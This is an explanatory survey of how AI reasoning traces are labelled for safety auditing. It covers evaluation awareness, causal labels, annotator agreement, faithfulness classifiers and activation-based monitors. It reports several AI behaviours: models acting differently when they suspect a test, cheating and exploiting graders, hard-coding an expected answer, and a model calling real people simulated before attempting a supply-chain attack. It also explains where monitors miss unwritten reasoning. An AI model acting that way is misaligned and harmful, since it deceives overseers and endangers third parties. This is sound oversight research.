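A model may also comment on its situation, and safety teams worry most about comments that it seems to be in a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is in use. Label schemes could include a category for written remarks about being tested, which are the easiest sign to look for, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

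Such remarks were already fairly common in 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model said it was being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. In one test it wrote "I think you're testing me" to an automated auditor trying to get it to agree with a political view. Chinese models made almost no such remarks at first. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that they came close to American models within a few months, and that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

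The highest figure comes from AISI's testing of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings of Taylor and colleagues. The same report says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi concludes from Google's safety report that evaluation awareness is much higher in this model, and that the evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

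Other published figures measure something else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview "privately considered" that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. "Privately" could mean in the trace or in the model's activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures based on activations. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice.

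| Model | What the figure counts | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calling out the tester or refusing to answer | About 13% | Transformer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which it "privately considered" a test | About 29% | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Runs of one test in which it considered whether it was under evaluation | 96% | 凤凰网 |
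| Claude Opus 5 | Transcripts where internal readouts link awareness to a choice | 32% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% | cheema |

The 13% and 96% figures come from different tests and count different things, so the rise from one to the other doesn't show a trend. A model that considers whether it is in a test may conclude that it isn't. The two figures for Mythos 5.2 are compatible because one includes any run in which the model raised the question, while the other includes only runs with a sign that awareness affected what it did.

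Written remarks also miss some cases. TechRadar's *Quand une IA apprend à tricher sans le dire*, a French press account, reports that Anthropic's researchers found hidden awareness of being evaluated in 7.6% of interactions with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already concluded that Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests influenced some of its behaviour even when the model didn't mention it. Awareness of monitoring may also reduce the number of remarks. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网 also reports.

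Even a clear remark that a model suspects a test does not establish that the suspicion changed its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the decisions of six models at OpenAI in tests with comparable decisions in real use. In each case, an agent working on a long task had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, although one would expect a model that recognises tests to do better in them. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a mistaken idea of what the test was measuring.

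Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. So "this looks like a test" may be less informative than "this looks like a test of whether I can finish under pressure". A label scheme that marks both as test awareness doesn't record what the agent thinks is being tested, which seems to be the part that affects behaviour.

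A small experiment on Anthropic's models seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The line also hints at the benchmark's purpose, which may be why it had an effect where OpenAI's plainer statement did not. The two experiments also used different models, and even the two Fable versions responded differently.

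The improvement may be limited to tasks that look like traps. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in the grader on an ordinary coding task. peralice's impression is that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does.

A model can also wrongly believe it is in a test, with serious results. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers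 behaved similarly, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

A model that writes "these people are simulated" and then attacks them in a test may have believed it, or may have produced a convenient reason for something it was going to do anyway. The sentence gets the same label in both cases, which makes it harder to excuse the behaviour on the grounds that the model thought the people weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat the behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the trace mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that decides so easily that people are not real could make the same mistake in ordinary use.

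### Causes in the world and causes of the answer

Causal labels are less common than the other two kinds, and schemes use them for different purposes. MR-ALIGN has fifteen labels in four groups, and *causal-reasoning* belongs to the group for handling knowledge, along with retrieval, analogy and comparison. To create the list, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 describe the steps of 2,000 examples in its own words, then group the resulting 2,713 different labels by meaning. The traces are answers to general-knowledge and science questions, so a typical causal step would be "Ice floats because water expands when it freezes."

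Chen, Wu and colleagues apply causal labels mainly to sentences about the model's own work. Their example of causal attribution is "Because divisibility by 2 and 11 are not independent, our initial assumption failed." Another label, *counterfactual thinking*, covers sentences about what would have happened if the model had done something else, such as dividing by a different number. They place both labels under reflection. The sentence about ice explains something in the world, while these sentences explain why a calculation went wrong, so a count of "causal steps" would mean different things under the two schemes.

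The word "because" adds to the confusion, since it can introduce a logical ground, a cause or a reason for acting. An agent might write that February has 29 days because 2028 is a leap year (a logical ground), that the test failed because the calendar table has a missing entry (a cause), and that it will return a fixed date because a rewrite would take too long (a reason for acting). A classifier that relies on the word alone will give all three the same label. The third use interests an auditor most, but it is a statement about the agent's goals.

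Causal labels become more useful when they record how strong a causal claim is. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels. Suppose an agent maintains a website, and failures have become more frequent since a software update:

- Association concerns what tends to occur together: "Failures are more common on machines with the update." Pearl writes this as $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ among cases where $x$ is observed.
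- Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts: "Removing the update will stop the failures." This is $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y$ if someone sets $x$.
- A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case: "This machine would have kept running without the update." This is $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would have followed from $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ are what actually occurred.

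*RAudit* (2026), a protocol for auditing a model's reasoning without access to the right answer, uses these levels to look for arguments that answer a question at one level with evidence from a lower one. An example is "Failures are more common with the update, so removing it will stop them." The updated machines may also be the oldest, and if age is causing the failures, removing the update will not stop them. Such a check could prevent a serious mistake when an agent is about to change a live system. It would do little against a malicious agent, because correct reasoning about interventions also makes sabotage more effective.

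These labels don't show what caused the model's own answer. Suppose two agents both write "The update caused the failures, so I will remove it," and both remove it. Someone then deletes the sentence and lets each agent continue from there. The first now leaves the update alone, while the second still removes it, so the sentence affected only the first agent's decision. Yet a classifier gives the sentence the same label and the same level on Pearl's scale in both traces, because the words are identical.

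Pearl's levels also apply to the study of traces. Chen, Wu and colleagues find that self-monitoring correlates with correct answers in MiniMax-M2, which is an association between a label and an outcome. Hsu and Arnesen find that an agent's behaviour changes when they tell it what a test measures. This is an intervention, but on the prompt rather than on a sentence in the trace.

MR-ALIGN adds a further complication, because it feeds its labels back into training. Wang and colleagues estimate how likely each label is to follow another in three sets of traces: those where thinking helped, those where it did harm, and all of them together. When they then train the model on a trace, each step $t$ receives the weight

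$$w_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\Pr(y_t \mid y_{t-1}, P^{\pm})}{\Pr(y_t \mid y_{t-1}, P)},\, m,\, M\right).$$

Here $y_t$ is the step's label (or pair of labels), and $y_{t-1}$ is the previous step's. $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities for helpful and harmful traces, $P$ is the probability for all traces, and the clip keeps the weight between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$. If causal reasoning follows retrieval twice as often in helpful traces as in general, that step counts double in a helpful trace, if the limits allow it. Training then encourages sequences typical of helpful traces and discourages those typical of harmful ones.

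This modestly raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy, from 34.1% to 37.3% on one set of general-knowledge questions and from 67.1% to 70.7% on a set of science questions. It also carries the risk for auditors that Korbak and colleagues saw in rewarding reasoning steps, because a causal explanation may now appear in the expected place only because training favoured it there.

### One sentence in three categories

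Thezvi quotes a line in which Gemini 4 Argon considers tampering with a compiler, the program that turns source code into software. The model writes that if it does so, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", and tells itself that it must not. The line fits all three labels because the model predicts the effect of an action (causal), comments on its own situation (metacognitive) and decides what to do (goal-directed). The line doesn't show whether the model objects to the tampering or to being found out.

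MR-ALIGN handles such overlaps by allowing two labels per step, while the eight-label scheme of Bogdan and colleagues, described earlier, assigns only one. None of the four schemes below has a label specifically for remarks about being tested, so a safety team would have to add one.

| Scheme | Goal-directed | Metacognitive | Causal | Where the categories overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Subgoal setting, backward chaining | Verification, backtracking | None | A backtracking sentence often includes the next plan |
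| Chen, Wu and colleagues | Problem structuring, strategic planning | Self-monitoring evaluation, strategy regulation, branch changing | Causal attribution, counterfactual thinking, some abductive reasoning (inferring the likeliest explanation) | Causal attribution and counterfactual thinking count as reflection; strategy regulation may state a new plan |
| Wang and colleagues | Decomposition, some chaining | Framing, backtracking, self-verification, evaluation | Causal-reasoning | A step can carry two labels, so it can belong to two categories |
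| Bogdan and colleagues | Plan generation | Uncertainty management, self checking | None | Plan generation includes comments on how the reasoning should go |

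## How accurate the labels are

A label can mislead an auditor in two ways. The classifier may mislabel the text, for example by marking a doubt as a plan. The auditor may also draw a false conclusion from a correct label, such as believing that a model caught its mistakes because many of its sentences are labeled "self checking". Researchers can find classifier errors by having several people label the same text and comparing the results, but this cannot expose a false conclusion about the model, because those people also see only the text.

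### Reference labels, precision and recall

Checking a classifier means comparing its labels with reference labels. Usually two or more people label a sample of traces independently. They then adjudicate, settling their disagreements by discussion or by a ruling from someone else. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which sorts steps and the links between them into categories, followed this procedure for traces on 31 science and mathematics questions. The researchers measured agreement before the discussion, since the discussion itself produces agreement. They then used the outcome to revise the definitions and the examples in the machine labeller's prompt.

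Their annotators disagreed most often about whether a step counted as "Reasoning" or as something else. In one sentence, the model noted that a point was a midpoint and proposed to use the midpoint formula. One person labelled this as reasoning and the other as planning, and both answers seem defensible. Adjudicating such a case sets a convention, so a classifier's accuracy is always accuracy relative to somebody's rulebook. (This also applies to ARBOR's parser and its score of 0.89.)

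Accuracy over all steps is of little use for judging how well a classifier assigns one particular label, so researchers use precision and recall for that. Precision is the share of the steps the classifier marked with the label that also have it in the reference. Recall is the share of the steps with the label in the reference that the classifier marked.

Reviewers confirmed 64% of ARBOR's flags for repetition, which is its precision, but its recall was only 37%, compared with 45% for the simple measure of text similarity. Even 37% may be too high, because Li and colleagues counted only confirmed repetitions among the steps they had shown to reviewers, which would leave out any repetition that every method missed.

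Part of the shortfall comes from how repetition is defined. One reviewer counted 21 of 45 steps that restated earlier content as repetition, but ARBOR treats restating a result as different from deriving it again. In 11 other cases, reviewers could not tell from the text whether a branch that the model had abandoned might still have succeeded. After seeing ARBOR's record of the branch, they settled nine of these cases and agreed with ARBOR's label in seven, though seeing the label may have influenced them.

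### Why rare labels need a different measure

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two labellers agree, makes labelling of a rare category look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\, p_{2c}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of items to which the first and second labeller give label $c$. The sum $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both labellers assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to three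 or more labellers.

Suppose two people search 100 sentences for plans to cheat. Both mark the same 2 sentences, each marks 2 more that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 94.

| | Second person marks it | Second person does not |
|---|---|---|
| First person marks it | 2 | 2 |
| First person does not | 2 | 94 |

They agree on 96 sentences, so $p_o = 0.96$. Each marks 4% of the sentences, so chance agreement is $0.04^2 + 0.96^2 = 0.9232$, and

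$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.9232}{1 - 0.9232} \approx 0.48.$$

The 96% agreement comes almost entirely from sentences that neither person found suspicious. If either person's labels are treated as correct, the other's have a precision and recall of only 50%. Someone who marked nothing would also agree with each of them on 96 sentences, but kappa would be 0. If the label were common, so that each person marked 50 sentences and they still disagreed on four, kappa would be 0.92.

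In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a language model's labels on 25 traces and judged nearly all of them correct. Their verdicts matched 92.6% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.067, so they hardly agreed about which labels were wrong.

The paper attributes the low kappa to the rarity of wrong labels and also reports an adjusted version, PABAK, of about 0.85. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains that PABAK assumes both labels are equally common. For a yes-or-no label it reduces to $2p_o - 1$, which is raw agreement on another scale. The two people looking for plans to cheat would score 0.92 on it, and so would the person who marked nothing. PABAK is the wrong correction for a safety label because the rare cases are the ones that matter.

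*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) offers a similar defence of low scores. It compares language models with human annotators as judges of whether coding agents overstepped their limits. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but scored just below zero on two other measures. The paper points out that violations are rare, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. This is true, but rarity doesn't lower kappa when there are no disagreements. Two people who mark exactly the same four sentences have a kappa of 1 however many sentences they both leave unmarked. A kappa near zero means that the judge's flags matched the human ones no better than chance, even if raw agreement was high.

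The disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, where the researchers suspect that judges lose track of an agent's cumulative resource use. Long runs are also the ones a safety team would most like to have a machine read. A paper should report all four counts for a rare label, as in the table above, so that readers can judge its accuracy for themselves.

### What human checks have found

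Bogdan and colleagues designed their eight-label scheme for English mathematics. In April 2026, Ki, Duh and Carpuat applied it to traces from four small open models in ten languages in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*. GPT-4o labeled the steps and recorded which earlier steps each one depended on. Unusually, the human check covered both the labels and the dependencies.

Three native speakers each of French, Russian and Chinese checked GPT-4o's labels. For every step, each speaker answered "yes", "not sure" or "no" to whether the tag was appropriate and whether the links to earlier steps were. Agreement among the three speakers of each language, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from 0.455 in French to 0.752 in Chinese for the tags, and from 0.618 to 0.733 for the links. The majority agreed with GPT-4o on 87.5% of the tags in French, 93.8% in Russian and 100% in Chinese, and on 87.5%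 of the links in all three languages.

These scores are good, but the test was very small. It covered two traces per language, both on easy problems, where traces average 19 steps. The study also used GPT-4o's labels on competition problems, where traces average 275 steps, and nobody checked those labels. The annotators saw GPT-4o's labels before giving their own, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to choose the same one from a list of eight.

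Other studies had people assign labels themselves. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) asked seven people to sort 84 passages into eight reasoning operations, with three people reading each passage, whereas the people who checked Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' Bloom labels covered 1,633 steps. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) asked people for only one judgement per trace, on whether the model mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it had no solution. In *RFEval* (2026), people identified the stance a model took and flaws in its reasoning. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which studies whether instructions to pursue profit make models more permissive, two people coded 100 of the trials.

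| Source | What the labellers judged | Kappa between people | Kappa between machine and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* | Whether the model mainly tries to solve the problem | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| *RFEval* | Stance | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | Kind of thinking in a step | 0.89 | 0.91 and 0.92 |
| *RFEval* | Flaws in reasoning | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* | Operation in a passage | 0.67 (Fleiss) | 0.72 |
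| *The Profit Alignment Problem* | Permissiveness of a response | 0.56 | 0.55 and 0.82 |

The two *RFEval* rows are the fairest to compare because they come from the same study. Identifying the model's stance was easier than identifying a flaw, for both people and machines. The other rows cover different tasks and annotators. The high figure for Bloom labels may be partly due to training, since one annotator was an author and the authors had trained the other. Outside annotators given the same definitions might agree less.

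In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, at least two of the three people agreed on a label for 81 passages, and GPT-5's label differed on 17 of them. An error rate of about one in five could easily produce a difference of a few percentage points between two models' labelled behaviour, particularly if the classifier is more accurate on one model's style.

In the last row of the table, the machine judges agreed well with one person and much less well with the other, a difference that one overall score can hide. Many of the disagreements between the two people were between neighbouring categories, and their kappa rose to 0.68 when the researchers asked only whether a response was permissive or not. A coarser label may therefore be better when the conclusion doesn't require finer categories.

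Confirming that a system applies one label accurately also doesn't show that its other judgements are accurate. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators accepted 94.4% of the points where a machine had detected a shift from one moral framework to another. But when people rated how coherent the reasoning was, they gave average scores of about 81 to all three groups of traces, whether the model kept to one framework or moved among several. The machine gave the same groups averages of 92, 65 and 60, with lower scores for traces that shifted between frameworks.

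### The same traces, three rates of faithfulness

Claims about how often models are faithful also rest on labels. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the classifier matters, using 10,276 traces from twelve open models. In every case, a researcher had inserted a hint toward a wrong answer and the model had switched to that answer. (The traces come from a companion study, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).) A trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer, and three classifiers made that judgement:

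- A program searched for 38 patterns of wording, such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4% of the traces as faithful.
- A combined classifier ran the same search, then passed the traces without a match to three language models, which voted. It counted 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, judged whether the hint had served as a *reason* for the answer. It counted 69.7%.

The spread is 12.9 percentage points on identical text and much larger for some kinds of hint. The table compares the combined classifier with Sonnet on two of the five kinds.

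| Kind of hint | Both say faithful | Only the combined classifier | Only Sonnet | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion, such as a professor's | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 |
| Information about the grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 |

For hints about someone's opinion, the combined classifier labeled 97.3% of traces faithful, and Sonnet labeled 53.9% faithful. Young attributes the gap to the classifiers looking for different things. Suppose a model writes that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and adds that it also arrives at B. The pattern search detects the mention of the hint, but Sonnet finds no admission that the answer *depended* on it, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason.

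In the grader row, the two classifiers disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 traces, nearly one in five. Their overall rates are only 2.9 points apart because the disagreements mostly cancel out. Young concludes that the choice of classifier barely matters here, but an auditor who wanted to pull out the unfaithful traces and read them would get a substantially different set from each classifier.

The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the combined classifier, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth under the combined classifier and third under Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the combined classifier and 74.8% under Sonnet, whereas an earlier study that used a different version of the model and a different prompt reported 39%.

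Young regards the competing readings as defensible and does not call any classifier correct. That seems right for mention and dependence, which are different questions. But some labels look more like mistakes. When a model wrote that an answer fit the "expected format", Sonnet labelled this as acknowledging a hint hidden in the question's metadata, which is a generous reading. The study has no human labels to separate mistakes from differences in definition. The three voting models also received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, so they could have missed a later acknowledgement.

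Young recommends that researchers publish the classifier's full prompt and report the range of results from at least two classifiers. This is inexpensive, since running Sonnet on all 10,276 traces cost $48.99.

### Human readers and the model's use of its text

When a pattern search finds that a model mentioned a professor, the result is correct about the text. An auditor who concludes that the model has disclosed what drove its answer is making a claim about the model. Agreement about the text, however strong, cannot support that claim. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people make one such claim, about which earlier sentence influenced a later one.

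The researchers took reasoning traces on primary-school arithmetic problems from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. For a chosen target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest and had the model write the target again. They ran the model without random sampling, so only the deletion could change the result. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the original target.

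Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants saw how the target would begin without that sentence and had to pick which of the four it was. The best performers earned a bonus.

Participants averaged 29% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. Those who took more time did no better, nor did those with a technical education or familiarity with AI. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but that option was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is worse than guessing, which suggests that participants shared a mistaken intuition.

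In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," but that intuition might favour a more obvious choice, the earlier sentence in which the model restates the distances. When the researchers deleted the "Hmm" sentence, the model started thinking about what to find first and did not state the distance at that point.

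This example also shows a limit of the test, which is that deleting one of two sources may change nothing even if the model normally uses both. The distance appears in the problem, so the model can still copy it after losing its own restatement. The remark about going step by step seems to have affected what the model wrote next more than it affected the arithmetic. The participants failed the question they were asked, but this doesn't show that they misunderstood how the model got its final answer. The problems were also easy enough that the models may not have needed the trace, and both models date from 2025.

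Annotators accepted most of the links that GPT-4o recorded for Ki and colleagues, so a reader can usually see how one step follows from another. But in the test by Levy and colleagues, readers' sense of which steps follow from which was a poor guide to what the model had used. An auditor therefore needs the deletion test described earlier to find out whether an agent's stated reason led to its decision.

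## Safety labels on sentences and matching signals inside the model

Running the deletion test on every step of every trace would be slow. Activations are a quicker source of evidence because the model already computes them as it writes. If a pattern of activations reliably accompanied sentences about harmful plans, a monitor could look for the pattern as well as the words, and might find it even when the words were missing. Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, built a labelled dataset to support this kind of monitoring.

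### Twenty behaviours in responses to harmful requests

The team gave about 500 harmful prompts from two public test sets to four open models: three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 or 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B. The models produced 52,473 sentences of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, gave each sentence up to three labels from a list of twenty behaviours, for a total of 66,620 labels.

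| Group | Behaviours | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the prompt and user | Rephrasing the prompt, speculating about motive, suspecting a test | 6,777 |
| Assessing safety and risk | Calling the prompt harmful; stating a safety, legal or ethical concern | 14,969 |
| Internal thinking | Uncertainty, planning the next step, self-correction, stating facts, summarising | 23,196 |
| Moving toward a safe response | Intending to refuse, looking for a harmless reading, suggesting a safe alternative | 11,709 |
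| Moving toward harmful compliance | Intending to comply, detailing a harmful method, noting a risk while doing so | 8,118 |
| Miscellaneous | Filler, other | 1,851 |

Unlike the mathematics schemes, the list has a label for remarks about being tested and distinguishes plans to refuse from plans to comply.

The researchers drew up the list by reading a sample of traces, with help from AI, but they report no human check of the labels themselves. This is a serious omission because machine labels often differ from human ones. When Gemini labelled the reasoning, it also had the first five sentences of the model's final response, which often showed whether the model had refused. Gemini could have labelled a vague sentence such as "Let me set out the steps" as harmful because of what came afterwards.

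The models very rarely stated an intention to comply with the harmful request. Only 168 of the 66,620 labels (0.25%) mark a sentence that directly states this intention, while 7,221 mark one that gives details of a harmful method. The models mostly gave these details without first announcing a decision, so a monitor that searched only for stated intent would have missed most of the harmful reasoning.

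Related models also differed widely. In the original 8-billion-parameter version of R1, 25 of 21,135 sentences (0.1%) expressed suspicion of a test, compared with 250 of 9,286 (2.7%) in the version DeepSeek released in May 2025.

To see whether the labels meant anything, the team compared them with harmfulness scores that a separate model gave the final responses. They used Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations:

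$$d = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}}{s}.$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average harmfulness with or without a given behaviour, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. Detailing a harmful method had a $d$ of +1.28 and suggesting a safe alternative had a $d$ of −1.45. Both are large, so the labels are associated with how harmful the responses are. But a model that is already going to refuse will both suggest alternatives and give a harmless answer, so the suggestion may not be what made the answer safer. The association may also be inflated because Gemini was given part of the response.

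### From labels to a detector

To turn labels into a detector, Chacón Menke and colleagues fed each sentence to a model along with the prompt and the preceding text. They recorded the activations at each layer and averaged them over the sentence's tokens, which gives one list of numbers, or vector, per layer. For each behaviour, they then averaged the vectors of all sentences with the label, did the same for all sentences without it, and subtracted:

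$$\vec{v} = \bar{\vec{a}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\vec{a}}_{\text{without}}.$$

The result is a direction in the model's activations. The detector scores new text by how closely its activations $\vec{a}$ point the same way, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\vec{a}, \vec{v}) = \frac{\vec{a} \cdot \vec{v}}{\lVert\vec{a}\rVert \, \lVert\vec{v}\rVert}.$$

Suppose each sentence's activations were only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for sentences with a legal concern and (1, 3) for the rest. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 0). A new sentence with activations (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with this direction, and one with activations (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.32.

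The team gave each layer a separation score, which is the average similarity for held-out sentences with the behaviour minus the average for those without it. The middle layers scored highest, so the detector for one 8-billion-parameter R1 model averages the similarities from layers 13, 14 and 15 at each token.

The false alarm rate depends on how much the two groups overlap, which can't be worked out from the gap between their averages. For rare behaviours, this rate determines whether a detector is usable. If a detector caught 90% of the 168 sentences with stated harmful intent and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise about 2,770 flags, of which only 151 would be correct.

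The published demonstration compares one harmful prompt with one safe prompt. Many of the safety behaviours scored higher throughout the harmful trace. But the score for "flag prompt as harmful" was also high at the start of the safe trace, as it was for other safe prompts. The researchers suggest that the model may screen every request before continuing. The direction could also reflect something that the openings of traces have in common.

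They also added a multiple of one of the vectors to the model's activations as it wrote. On a prompt that had previously produced a harmful response, this pushed the text toward legal concerns, refusal or safer suggestions, depending on which vector they added.

None of this shows that the detector finds intent the model hasn't written down. Every positive example is a sentence that states the behaviour. The activations also come from a model reading text, and models other than the one in the demonstration wrote about 60% of the sentences in the dataset. The vector may therefore represent "this sentence mentions a legal concern" and have little to do with what the model is about to do. Chacón Menke and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a behaviour looks similar inside the model whether or not it appears in the text, and they leave testing this to future work. Such a test needs cases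 where the trace doesn't mention the behaviour but researchers know from another source what the model intended.

### Scoring each step from its text

If activations mostly repeat what the words show, it may be simpler to score the words. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, score every step of a trace as it appears, and can intervene before the model reaches its answer. A program cuts the trace into steps $t_i$, and each step gets three scores between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe):

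$$S(t_i) = 0.3\,S_{\text{lex}}(t_i) + 0.5\,S_{\text{sem}}(t_i) + 0.2\,S_{\text{policy}}(t_i).$$

The lexical score comes from a list of sensitive words and patterns. The semantic score comes from a small language model that checks for risks in the meaning, such as evasive phrasing. The policy score depends on both the step and the wider trace, to catch plans whose individual steps look harmless.

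The system lets a clearly safe step pass and stops the reasoning at a clearly unsafe one. For steps in between, it generates several paraphrases and scores those too. If the scores vary widely, it rewrites the step, on the theory that a safe statement should remain safe when reworded.

The team tested SFCoT on Qwen3-8B with 195 prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. The prompts succeeded 58.97% of the time with no defence, 45.13% with a filter on the final answer and 12.31% with SFCoT. Without the paraphrase check, the rate was 18.46%. When SFCoT cut off suspect steps instead of rewriting them, the rate was 13.85%, only three more prompts than with rewriting, but the average quality rating of the answers fell from 4.6 to 2.1 out of 5.

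These results are promising but preliminary. Pan and colleagues describe the 195 prompts as a sample for "rapid validation and debugging", so the system may partly overfit that sample. The system also made the model worse at ordinary work. Its score on school mathematics fell from 89.84% to 82.67%.

The weights are another problem. The coding agent's sentence "I will return the expected date for that one input" contains no sensitive words and sounds harmless out of context, so probably only the policy score would be low. If that score is 0 and the other two are 1, the step still gets 0.8. And if the agent makes the edit without writing the sentence, SFCoT has nothing to score.

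### When internal evidence and monitoring come apart

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different team from ARBOR's, tested both kinds of evidence on the same behaviour in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In one of their two studies, the internal analysis found some support for the stated reasoning, but the monitor failed. In the other, the monitor succeeded, but the internal analysis found nothing.

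The study of monitor failure used 200 tasks in which DeepSeek-14B, a small open reasoning model, examined code for security flaws. The team used fixed rules to label whether each analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data and assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations, to predict these labels from the model's activations as it reread its own text. The probes recovered the labels with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98.

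However, a classifier that saw only the words did about as well. The probes also had no greater advantage on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by a larger model. (In 170 cases, the text was the explanation the model gave after its reasoning ended.) A high score may show only that the activations contain the words. The detector of Chacón Menke and colleagues, which also works on labelled text that the model is reading, has the same weakness.

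The team therefore held the activations fixed along the direction that the probe used for "identifies a vulnerability" and had the model write its analysis again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, and the identification of a vulnerability disappeared from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained one. These differences are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p$ = 0.051 and 0.034), without correction for multiple tests. They are modest evidence that the direction has some effect on the answer.

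The monitor in this study was a jury of three OpenAI models. It received the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It was right 42% of the time on DeepSeek-14B, whereas always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three reasoning models, it identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

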